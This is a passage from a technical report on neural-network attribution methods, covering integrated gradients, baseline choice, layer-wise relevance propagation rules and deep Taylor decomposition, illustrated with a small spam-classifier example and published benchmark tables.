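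When features are yes/no, two networks can give every possible email the same score and still get different attributions, despite implementation invariance. Suppose a developer replaces the neuron for the link and the attachment, ReLU(2·x3 + x4 − 2), with ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1). Every possible email keeps its score, since both versions add a point only when both properties are present. But the link and the attachment now get 1/2 each instead of 2/3 and 1/3. The attributions change because the path passes through values between 0 and 1, such as x3 = 0.8, which no email has. The two networks differ only at such values.

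The straight line is one of many paths from the baseline to the input. For any path γ(α), a path method computes

r_i = ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (γ(α)) · γ_i′(α) dα

All path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, dummy and linearity, but they divide the total differently. If the path adds the first trigger word completely before the second, the first gets 1 and the second 0, which violates symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues claim that only the straight path always preserves symmetry. For any other path, their proof constructs a symmetric function where that path gives two equal features unequal relevance.

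### From cost sharing to features

The formula comes from a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, which economists use to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. All demands rise from zero in the same proportion, and each participant pays the extra cost that their own demand causes along the way. Integrated gradients is this rule with features as the participants, the output as the cost and the baseline as zero demand.

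Another rule from the same literature, by Shapley and Martin Shubik, switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values, and SHAP approximates them. Calculating them exactly for n features involves n! orders, which is impossible for an image with 10,000 pixels.

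Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley values on the function min(x1, x2), using a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line between them, x1 is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients attribute the whole change of 1 to x1 and nothing to x2. Shapley values are computed by switching the features from baseline to input one at a time. In either order, the output stays at 0 after the first switch and rises to 1 after the second, so each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

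A weakness of integrated gradients is that they can change sharply when the input changes slightly. If the input in the example is changed to (1, 1.01), they give all the relevance to x1, and if it is changed to (1.01, 1), they give it all to x2, whereas the Shapley values stay at 1/2 each. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that integrated gradients can be this sensitive in networks with ReLU or maximum functions. If the network's gradient changes gradually, the relevances can change only at a limited rate.

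Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example that favours integrated gradients. The function is x1¹⁰⁰·x2, the baseline is zero and both features equal 2, so the output is 2¹⁰¹. Shapley values split this equally between the two features. Integrated gradients give 100/101 of it to x1, in proportion to how often each feature occurs as a factor.

In the spam classifier, the Shapley values for the link and the attachment are 1/2 each. They are computed only from inputs in which each property is either fully present or absent, so they don't depend on how the neuron behaves for fractions of a link, and here they seem the better answer.

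### Corrections to the uniqueness claims

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They relied on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not apply to neural networks and that the claim is false. In cost sharing, a higher demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall when a feature rises, as the spam score does when the sender is known, so some relevances must be negative.

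Once negative values are possible, the four axioms also allow paths that double back. For example, the product x1·x2 never falls as either feature rises from 0 to 1. A path could raise x1 and then x2 to 1, lower them to 0 in the same order, and then raise them again in that order. This path gives −1 to x1 and 2 to x2. The total is 1, as completeness requires, but x1 appears to lower an output that it can only increase. No average over paths that move steadily towards the input could produce this result.

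Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative relevances whenever the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average attributions over paths along which no feature reverses direction. The result extends to ReLU networks under some technical conditions. Integrated gradients and the Shapley values are both such averages.

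The claim about symmetry was also too strong. Lerma and Lucas gave a counterexample in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021). The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, so a method can use the straight line in those cases and a curved path in all others without violating it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by requiring that relevances stay the same when a feature's unit changes, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Plain gradients lack this property. For path methods, the requirement means that the path must have the same shape for every input and baseline. Among single paths that never turn back, only the straight line also satisfies symmetry.

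Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also derive integrated gradients from other sets of axioms. One set includes proportionality, which requires each feature's relevance to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. This is reasonable for investors who pool their money, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it is less obviously sensible for a neural network. They doubt that any one attribution method is best for every purpose.

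### What the baseline decides

None of these theorems determines the baseline, which is the most important choice for most users. The table gives the integrated gradients for the example email with three baselines, and the average of two of them.

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Each trigger word | Link | Attachment | Known sender | Signature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No properties | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
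| One trigger word and a known sender | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All six properties | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of the first and third rows | −1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | −1/2 | 3/2 | 2 |

With all six properties as the baseline, the missing signature gets the whole difference of 3, because it is the only feature that differs. This correctly explains why the email scores higher than one with all six properties, but few users would want to know that. Higgs and colleagues consider an explicit baseline an advantage because it specifies the comparison being explained.

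Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, but the first two baselines in the table both score exactly zero and lead to different explanations. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal. For example, an attacker could bring the "elephant" score of a microscope photograph to zero with changes too small for anyone to notice. If that photograph were the baseline, the relevances would partly describe the microscope.

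"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a black image as the baseline for image models and an embedding of zeros for text models, although no token has this embedding. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit for unimportance.

Any feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assign zero to the pixels of a black ball, as gradient × input does. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a medical classifier that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar and the baseline were both 0, the feature would get no attribution, although such a value would be fatal. Ancona and colleagues trace the problem to the baseline's use as a stand-in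 for a missing value. The baseline must also be a possible input, so a real value equal to it can't be distinguished from a missing one.

### Alternatives to a black image

Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several other baselines for images. The maximum-distance baseline gives every pixel the value farthest from its actual one, so no pixel automatically gets zero attribution. But the object's outlines remain visible, so this baseline does not represent missing information. A blurred copy hides the details better, but it gives fine textures more attribution than smooth areas, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred. Random noise avoids both problems, although some pixels will match the noise by chance.

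Averaging over many random baselines removes most of these chance matches. In expected gradients, each draw combines a random picture from the training data, used as the baseline, with a random α. The relevance of feature i is the average of (x_i − x′_i)·∂f/∂x_i, calculated at the point each draw gives. The relevances then add up to the output minus the average output at the baselines. In the last row of the table, the average of two baselines gives every feature some relevance, and the total is 1 − (−1) = 2. Sturmfels and colleagues note that expected gradients need more samples than a single baseline does before the total settles.

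Hanxiao Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, takes the baseline from the network instead of from human ideas of emptiness. The maximum-entropy baseline is the input for which the class probabilities p_i are as even as possible, measured by the entropy

H = −Σ p_i · log p_i

A maximum-entropy baseline has to be found only once for each network, using a procedure like training that adjusts the input instead of the weights. More than one input may meet this criterion. In the spam classifier, every input with a score of 0 gives maximum entropy, including the first two baselines in the table.

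*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends a baseline on the border between two classes, as close as possible to the input. With the closest such point as the baseline for the example email, integrated gradients assigns 0.60 to the missing signature, 0.27 to the link, 0.07 each to the attachment and the known sender, and nothing to the trigger words. This baseline is so close to the email that no neuron switches on or off between them. The method therefore uses only the gradient at the email itself, and saturation is a problem again.

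### Which baseline does best in tests

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines on 1,000 photographs that the image network Inception V4 had classified correctly, but did not name a best one. They replaced the most relevant pixels with average or blurred values and measured how fast the logit of the correct class fell. Training pictures and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test blurred the pixels, which suggests that a test favours baselines that remove information the way it does. When they instead covered a box around the centre of the relevances, all baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random scores.

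Tan tested more baselines on two small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and on ResNet18, a larger network, for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The test replaced the pixels that had positive relevance with the matching pixels of the maximum-entropy baseline and measured how much less certain the network became, with a larger drop counting as a better score.

| Baseline | Fully connected network, MNIST | Convolutional network, MNIST | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
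|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.250 | 0.504 | 0.381 |
| Blurred copy | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Uniform noise | 0.210 | 0.471 | 0.447 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Average of training data | 0.274 | 0.503 | 0.382 |
| Maximum entropy, same value for all pixels | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, separate value for each pixel | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
| Random relevances, for comparison | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

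A version of the maximum-entropy baseline scored best on both digit networks, and Gaussian noise scored best on ResNet18. The test replaces pixels with Tan's maximum-entropy baseline, so it may favour that baseline. On ResNet18, the black, blurred and average baselines scored about the same as each other and not much better than random relevances.

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tested baselines on tabular data and found that the choice of baseline had large effects, but that no baseline was best everywhere. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often give too much relevance to an irrelevant background. Using an average as the baseline can also cause problems. Higgs and colleagues warn that the mean state of a physical system may never occur, so a network trained on real states may respond to it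 unpredictably.

*FRInGe* (2026) describes two main ways researchers try to make the result less dependent on one arbitrary baseline. Some average over a distribution of baselines, and others construct a set of baselines that imitates the combinations behind the Shapley values. In both cases, someone still has to choose the distribution or the set. The checklist by Sarpong and Commey therefore treats the baseline as part of the method and requires studies to report it along with the path.

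### Noise along the path and other routes

Integrated gradients for photographs often assign relevance to scattered pixels unrelated to the object. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) found that the path is one source of this noise. In one photograph, the output hardly changed after α = 0.3, but the gradients stayed large to the end of the path. At each step, the contributions of different pixels almost cancelled each other, which kept the total correct. But a single pixel's contributions did not always cancel over the path, because gradients at different steps tended to be similar.

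Guided Integrated Gradients instead chooses the path step by step. At each step, it selects the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients among the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the picture, and moves only those towards the picture. Pixels with large gradients move later, when their gradients may have fallen. The relevances still add up to the difference in output. But the path now depends on the network, so linearity is no longer guaranteed, and the steps for one picture can't run in parallel because each depends on the one before.

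A free path may also stray far from the training data. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore offer a version that has to return to the straight line at fixed points. Adding more points keeps the path closer to the line but makes it more likely to pass through noisy regions. The straight line has a similar problem, since the half-faded photographs along it also differ from normal ones.

Other methods change the path. One starts from a blurred picture and gradually sharpens it. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses a distance that depends on the network and follows the shortest path under that distance. It argues that this path can preserve symmetry for that network, although only the straight line does so for every function. *FRInGe* moves the path into a space of probability distributions.

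*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses an integration path that adds a picture's coarse structure before its fine detail. It compares this path with the straight and guided paths on a ResNet18 network, using 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The measure, DiffID, is high when adding the top-ranked pixels quickly raises the class score and deleting them quickly lowers it.

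| Baseline | Straight path | Guided path | Spectral path |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero image | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

With the all-zero image as the baseline, the spectral path scores more than twice as high as the straight one, but with the blurred copy it leads by only 0.010, and the guided path does worse than the straight line. Replacing the all-zero image with a blurred copy raises the score of ordinary integrated gradients by 0.148, more than the guided path gains with the all-zero image. The spectral path's developers ran this comparison themselves, on one network. For a user who already has integrated gradients running, trying a second baseline takes less work than changing the path, and in this test it produced most of the improvement.

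## Computing layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides the score among the features using one forward pass and one backward pass. The user has to choose a propagation rule, the formula that divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs, but not a path or a baseline. Different rules can rank different features highest.

### Conservation and messages

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. In the forward pass, a neuron i with the value a_i contributes z_ij = a_i·w_ij to a neuron j in the next layer, where w_ij is the weight of the connection. With the bias b_j, the sum in neuron j is z_j = Σ z_ij + b_j. In the backward pass, neuron j has a relevance R_j, and the part of it that goes to input i is the message R_i←j. The messages have to meet two conditions:

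- The messages from a neuron add up to its relevance, so Σ R_i←j over all inputs i equals R_j.
- The messages to a neuron add up to its relevance, so R_i equals Σ R_i←j over all neurons j that it feeds.

Both sums run over the same messages, so every layer has the same total relevance, a property called conservation. The output neuron's relevance is the score f(x), so the relevances of the features also add up to f(x).

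Many formulas meet these conditions. Bach and colleagues stress that they define LRP by these constraints, not by an algorithm, and that algorithms that satisfy them may give different results. Conservation doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation. Their counterexample is a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions. In the spam example, the neuron for the link and the attachment contributes 1 to the output and the neuron for the sender contributes −1, so the rule would give each neuron half of the score of 1. The total is correct, but the known sender counts as evidence for spam.

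Bach and colleagues suggest an optional constraint on the relative sizes of the messages. When a neuron has a positive sum and positive relevance, an input with a larger positive contribution should not receive less relevance than one with a smaller positive contribution. This doesn't exclude the counterexample, because the constraint doesn't cover negative contributions.

### The basic rule

The simplest rule, LRP-0, divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the contributions:

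R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

An input that pushes against the sum gets relevance with the opposite sign to the neuron's. For the example email, the calculation has three parts:

- The output neuron has a sum of 1 and a relevance of 1, so each input's relevance equals its contribution. The neuron for the words gets 0, the neuron for the link and the attachment gets 1, and the neuron for the sender gets −1. The bias keeps 1.
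- The neuron for the link and the attachment has a sum of 1, made up of 2 from the link, 1 from the attachment and −2 from the bias. Its relevance is 1, so the link gets 2, the attachment gets 1 and the bias keeps −2.
- The neuron for the sender has a sum of 1, all of it from the known sender. Its relevance is −1, so the known sender gets −1 and the missing signature gets 0.

The feature relevances are (0, 0, 2, 1, −1, 0). They sum to 2, and the two biases receive 1 − 2 = −1, so the total is 1, as conservation requires.

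The trigger words receive no relevance because their neuron has the value 0 for this email and contributes nothing to the score. Integrated gradients with the all-zero baseline gave the two words one point in total, whereas in LRP that point stays with the bias of the output neuron. The words matter because they prevent a deduction, but LRP-0 only distributes contributions that the neurons made.

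A rule that assigns a share of the relevance to the bias conserves relevance only if we count the bias as an input. Bach and colleagues note that users can redistribute this share to the other inputs if necessary. Suppose we divide each bias's share in the spam classifier equally among the inputs of its neuron. The relevances are then (1/6, 1/6, 4/3, 0, −2/3, 0), which add up to 1. But the attachment's relevance is now 0, which is wrong because deleting the attachment would lower the score by 1.

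### Equality with gradient × input

Shrikumar and colleagues proved that LRP-0 gives the same relevances as gradient × input for every network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, if the sum in the denominator includes the bias. The proof works backwards through the layers to show that R_j = a_j·g_j for every neuron, where g_j is the derivative of the output with respect to a_j.

1. For the output neuron, the relevance is the output itself and the derivative is 1, so the claim holds.
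2. Suppose that it holds for all neurons in one layer, and take a neuron j in this layer that is on. Its value equals its sum, a_j = z_j. The message to input i is (a_i·w_ij / z_j)·z_j·g_j, and z_j cancels, which leaves a_i·w_ij·g_j.
3. If neuron j is off, its value is 0 and so is its relevance, so the message is 0. The derivative along this route is also 0.
4. Adding up the messages gives R_i = a_i·Σ w_ij·g_j, where the sum runs over the neurons that are on. By the chain rule, this sum is the derivative of the output with respect to a_i, so the claim also holds for the layer below.

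For the features, a_i is x_i, so the relevance is the gradient multiplied by the input. Max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several values, do not change this result, because LRP assigns all the relevance to the largest value and the gradient also passes only through that value.

LRP-0 therefore has the weaknesses of gradient × input, including saturation and noise. Implementing it for ReLU networks is also unnecessary, because multiplying the standard gradient by the input gives the same scores without dividing by small sums.

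Ancona and colleagues explain that with other nonlinear functions, LRP-0 still multiplies the input by a kind of gradient, but with the derivative of each nonlinear function σ(z) replaced by the ratio σ(z)/z. The ratio and the derivative are equal for a ReLU. The table compares them for tanh, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and softplus, log(1 + e^z), which is a smooth version of the ReLU.

| Function | Sum z | Derivative | σ(z)/z |
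|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 0.50 | 70 |

For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. It stays well above zero where the function is almost flat, so LRP suffers less from saturation than gradient × input does. The sigmoid and softplus are not zero at z = 0, so the ratio becomes very large for sums near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the rule failed to produce meaningful relevances for networks with these functions. The relevance was concentrated on a few features, which they suspect was caused by the large ratios. A short list of features from such a network may therefore reflect a few sums near zero rather than a decision that depends on few features.

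### Rules that reduce noise

LRP-0 gives large relevances when big contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 10 and −9.99, a sum of 0.01 and a relevance of 0.01. The neuron hardly affects the output, but LRP-0 assigns its inputs relevances of 10 and −9.99. Many such neurons can fill a heatmap with strong positive and negative values that have little to do with the decision. The other rules limit this in different ways.

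The ε rule adds a small positive number ε to the denominator, or subtracts it if the sum is negative:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j ± ε) · R_j

The ε-rule multiplies every relevance message from a neuron with sum z_j by |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε), which leaves the message's sign unchanged. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 0.99 for a sum of 10 but only 0.09 for a sum of 0.01, so the rule mainly weakens neurons with small sums. The relevance removed this way is lost, and Bach and colleagues point out that a very large ε absorbs all the relevance. The equality with gradient × input holds only as ε approaches zero.

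The γ rule gives positive weights more influence. It replaces each weight w with w + γ·max(0, w), does the same to the bias, and then applies LRP-0. According to Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation*, the 0, ε and γ rules are special cases of one formula, which changes the weights and adds ε to the denominator. If a layer's inputs are never negative, as after a ReLU, a larger γ makes negative contributions count for less.

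The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i←j = (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j

Here z_ij⁺ and z_ij⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are their totals, including the bias. Conservation requires α − β = 1. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign. In their example, α = β = 1/2, inputs that lower the sum receive relevance of the same sign as inputs that raise it. According to the documentation of Zennit, a library for LRP, the most common values in the newer notation are α = 2 with β = 1, and α = 1 with β = 0.

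Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule, which counts only positive contributions. Each message is then either zero or has the same sign as the relevance of the neuron it comes from. The table gives the messages for the neuron whose contributions nearly cancel.

| Rule | Input that contributes 10 | Input that contributes −9.99 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 10 | −9.99 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.909 | −0.908 |
| γ = 1 | 0.020 | −0.010 |
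| α = 2, β = 1 | 0.020 | −0.010 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.010 | 0 |

All of these rules give less relevance to near-cancelling inputs, but the z⁺ rule does so by ignoring negative contributions. Applied to both layers of the spam classifier, it gives (0, 0, 1/3, 1/6, 0, 0), so the known sender no longer counts as evidence against spam. Ancona and colleagues object to deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind this rule, because it assumes that the input contains no negative evidence, which they found to be untrue in their tasks.

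Two more rules are useful for the first layer, where the inputs are features and not the values of other neurons. The w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the values of the features. The bounded-input rule, or zᴮ rule, uses the lowest possible value l and the highest possible value h of a feature. The share of input i is proportional to

- w_ij · (x_i − l) if the weight is positive;
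- |w_ij| · (h − x_i) if the weight is negative.

A feature therefore receives relevance for its distance from the value that would have lowered the neuron's sum the most. JuliaHub lists the rule as common for pixels. The rule can give relevance to a black pixel, while gradient × input and integrated gradients with a black baseline cannot.

The same applies to properties that an email lacks. An email with only a shortened link and an attachment also scores 1, but the neuron for the words is on and lowers the score by one point. LRP-0 assigns this −1 to the neuron's bias. The bounded-input rule assigns −1/2 to each trigger word, correctly treating their absence as evidence against spam.

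### The rules applied to the spam example

The next table compares different rules for the lower layer of the spam classifier, using the original example email. The output neuron always uses LRP-0.

| Rule in the lower layer | Each trigger word | Link | Attachment | Known sender | Signature | Total of the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, or ε near zero | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| ε = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 1 |
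| γ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 1, β = 0 (z⁺) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bounded input, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| w² | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | −1/10 | −9/10 | 0 |

None of these rules gives the trigger words any relevance, because the output neuron passes none to their neuron. The order of the other features by absolute relevance depends on the rule. The link comes first with LRP-0, the known sender with the αβ and bounded-input rules, and the missing signature with the w² rule, because its weight of 3 is the largest in its neuron.

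With ε = 1, the feature relevances happen to add up to the score, although the rule has absorbed relevance in both neurons. With α = 2 and β = 1, the known sender gets −2 from a neuron with a relevance of −1. Conservation fails because this neuron has no negative contributions, so the β part of the formula has nothing to subtract. The condition α − β = 1 therefore ensures conservation only if each neuron has contributions of both signs.

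With the z⁺ rule, the link and the attachment get 2/3 and 1/3, the same as with integrated gradients. The two methods agree whenever a neuron has only positive weights and is off at the all-zero baseline. The straight path then raises all the neuron's contributions in proportion, so integrated gradients also divide its value in proportion to the contributions.

### Different rules at different depths

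Early applications used one rule for all layers, according to *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019). Current practice combines several rules. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, recommend LRP-0 near the output, the ε rule in the middle layers and the γ rule in the lower layers. Zennit's documentation gives the same sequence, except that it lists the αβ rule for the lower layers. For images, the first layer often uses the bounded-input rule.

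In the upper layers, which have relatively few neurons, LRP-0 keeps the signs that distinguish one class from another. Noise builds up as relevance moves down the network, so the lower layers use rules that suppress it. In the spam example, LRP-0 in the output neuron and the z⁺ rule below it give (0, 0, 2/3, 1/3, −1, 0). This combination keeps the evidence against spam, which the z⁺ rule alone would lose, and avoids the inflated relevance of 2 for the link.

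*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) describes a similar combination for image networks, called LRP-Composite. It uses the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers, where each neuron receives input from a small patch, and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, where each neuron receives input from the whole layer below. When every layer uses the z⁺ rule, heatmaps for different classes tend to look alike. LRP-Composite's heatmaps changed with the class, but they still depended little on the weights of the later convolutional layers.

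The reasons for choosing one combination of rules over another are weak. Montavon and colleagues appeal to properties such as "spurious variations" and the spreading of relevance, which Sixt and Landgraf call rather vague. Sixt and Landgraf also quote the chapter's advice to ask the human "what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". A user who follows this advice chooses the explanation that looks clearest, though the network may well have reached its decision in a messier way. Studies that report LRP results therefore need to state the rule used for each layer. Attention and normalisation layers need additional rules.

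### Equal functions with different explanations

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP violates implementation invariance. Training can arrive at either of two networks that compute the same function, depending on its random starting weights, and they consider it undesirable for the explanation to depend on this. Their example consists of two networks with two features:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

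g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks give the same output for every input, because their inner sums differ only when x1 is below 1, and both outputs are then 0. At the input (3, 1), both networks output 1.

Whether LRP explains them differently depends on the rule and on how the bias is treated. The table's values are calculated from the formulas for this report, not taken from Sundararajan and colleagues. In the second row, each bias's share of the relevance is divided among the inputs in proportion to their contributions.

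| Method | Relevances for f | Relevances for g |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, each bias keeps its share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP-0, each bias hands its share to the inputs | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| γ = 1, each bias keeps its share | (1.5, −0.25) | (1.6, −0.33) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

The position of the bias explains the second row. In f, the bias of −1 is in the last neuron, which receives contributions of 3 and −1 from the two features, so the output of 1 splits into 3/2 and −1/2. In g, the bias is in the first neuron for x1, which receives no other feature. That neuron has the value 2 and passes its whole relevance of 2 to x1, while x2 gets −1.

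If each bias keeps its share, LRP-0 gives the same result for both networks. The same holds for any ReLU networks that compute the same function, wherever that function has a gradient, because the relevances equal gradient × input and the gradient depends only on the function. The objection therefore doesn't apply to this version of LRP, but it does apply to the γ rule, even when the biases keep their shares, and to versions that redistribute the biases' shares so that the features' relevances add up to the score. People use these versions to improve on gradient × input, so the objection still matters.

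Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to LRP's use of ratios of differences in place of gradients, because the chain rule does not apply to such ratios. They write the formula as an inequality, but its two sides are equal when a single number h lies between the feature and the output, because the change in h cancels. The difficulty arises when several neurons or a bias contribute to one sum, since the LRP rule must then specify how to divide the change among them.

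The group that developed LRP treats its dependence on the network's structure as part of the design. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, the method "leverages the structure of the model to decompose its prediction". This description does not address the two networks above, but it suggests a defence. Two networks can reach the same output by different calculations, and someone who wants to know how a particular network reached it may want the explanations to differ. The defence is less convincing for someone who wants to know which properties of an email made the filter block it, because moving a bias from one neuron to another leaves the filter's behaviour unchanged and so should not change the answer.

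### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues offered the rules as reasonable ways to satisfy the constraints. In 2017, Montavon and colleagues proposed a theory to derive them, deep Taylor decomposition. It starts from the first-order Taylor formula

f(x) = f(x̃) + ∇f(x̃) · (x − x̃)

which is exact for a ReLU network if no neuron switches on or off between x̃ and x. If f(x̃) = 0, the whole output is a sum of one product for each feature, and these products are the relevances. The point x̃ is the root point.

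Applying the formula to the whole network causes problems. The nearest root point may be an adversarial example that differs from the input by an invisible amount, it may be hard to find, and the gradient of a deep network is noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the formula to one neuron at a time. For a neuron with the weights w and the bias b, it moves from the input x in some direction v until the sum reaches zero. The share of input i is then

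w_i·v_i / Σ w_k·v_k

and each direction gives a different rule. Moving in the direction of the weights gives the w² rule, and reducing only the inputs with positive weights gives the z⁺ rule.

The neuron for the link and the attachment has weights 2 and 1, a bias of −2 and the input (1, 1). Lowering both inputs at the same rate brings its sum to zero at (2/3, 2/3). Each input has moved by 1/3, and multiplying these changes by the weights gives 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, the same as the z⁺ rule. Lowering the inputs in proportion to their weights instead brings the sum to zero at (3/5, 4/5) and gives products of 4/5 and 1/5. LRP-0 corresponds to the root point (0, 0), which is not valid here because the neuron is off there and its gradient is zero.

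The theory extends this from one neuron to a deep network by assuming that each neuron's relevance equals its value multiplied by a positive constant. The constant then cancels, and the same rules apply in every layer.

Sixt and Landgraf argue that the derivation does not hold. The constant can't be the same for all inputs, because a different input can change a neuron's relevance completely. It could be constant near an input x, but only if the root points stay within the linear region of x, the set of inputs around x with the same gradient. Sixt and Landgraf prove that going layer by layer does not enlarge this region, so the restriction that made the formula hard to apply to the whole network remains. The rules also don't ensure that the root points stay inside the region.

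Sixt and Landgraf tested this on a small network with three layers, ten inputs and random weights. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradients at the input and at the root points. If the theory held, the two would always be equal. With the γ rule and γ = 1, they were equal for 38.70% of the root points. For 13.85% of the root points, the network's output was the same as at the original input, so moving to the root point explained nothing about the output. The other rules also failed to give equal gradients at all root points. An untrained network is enough to refute a general claim, but this test doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they can have many more linear regions.

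Their other main objection concerns the choice of root points within the region. If the root points don't change when the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. This is gradient × input measured from x̃ instead of from zero, so the theory has gained nothing over the gradient. If the root points do change with the input, the formula contains an additional term that depends on how they change. The theory hardly restricts this term, so a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus would remove the linear regions, but a network with n layers would then require derivatives of order n.

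The criticism weakens the argument, which Sixt and Landgraf found in several reviews, that LRP can be trusted because of its theory. It does not prove that the relevances are wrong, since the rules came before the theory and may still pick out the features a network uses. Only tests on real networks can establish whether they do. Shapley values have a stronger theoretical foundation because four axioms determine them uniquely, and Sixt and Landgraf note that deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

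### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass, for both gradients and the αβ rule, as a game between two players who start at the output and move towards the features. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues to one of the neuron's inputs. If the connection to that input has a negative weight, the turn passes to the opponent. A feature's relevance is the total weight of the routes that reach it on the first player's turn, minus the total weight of those that reach it on the opponent's turn.

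In the simpler version, the Stopping Game, chance selects the next input in proportion to the absolute weights, and the game multiplies the weight of the route by the sum of these absolute weights. The best strategy is to continue at neurons that are on and to stop at those that are off. For the spam classifier, the route to the signature works out as follows:

- The output neuron has three connections with absolute weights of 1. Chance selects the neuron for the sender with a probability of 1/3, and the game multiplies by 3. The connection has a negative weight, so it is now the opponent's turn.
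- The neuron for the sender has weights of 1 and 3. Chance selects the signature with a probability of 3/4, and the game multiplies by 4.

The route has a total weight of 1/3 × 3 × 3/4 × 4 = 3. It counts for the opponent, so the signature gets −3, which is the plain gradient. The paper proves that the Stopping Game gives the plain gradient for every ReLU network.

In the Routing Game, the players choose the inputs themselves, and a temperature determines how strongly they prefer the best one. At a temperature of 1, they choose in proportion to the contributions, which gives the αβ rule. The ε in the denominator becomes an option to leave the game with a payoff of log ε. Deep Taylor decomposition had derived only the case with α = 1 and β = 0 and left the general rule as an open problem.

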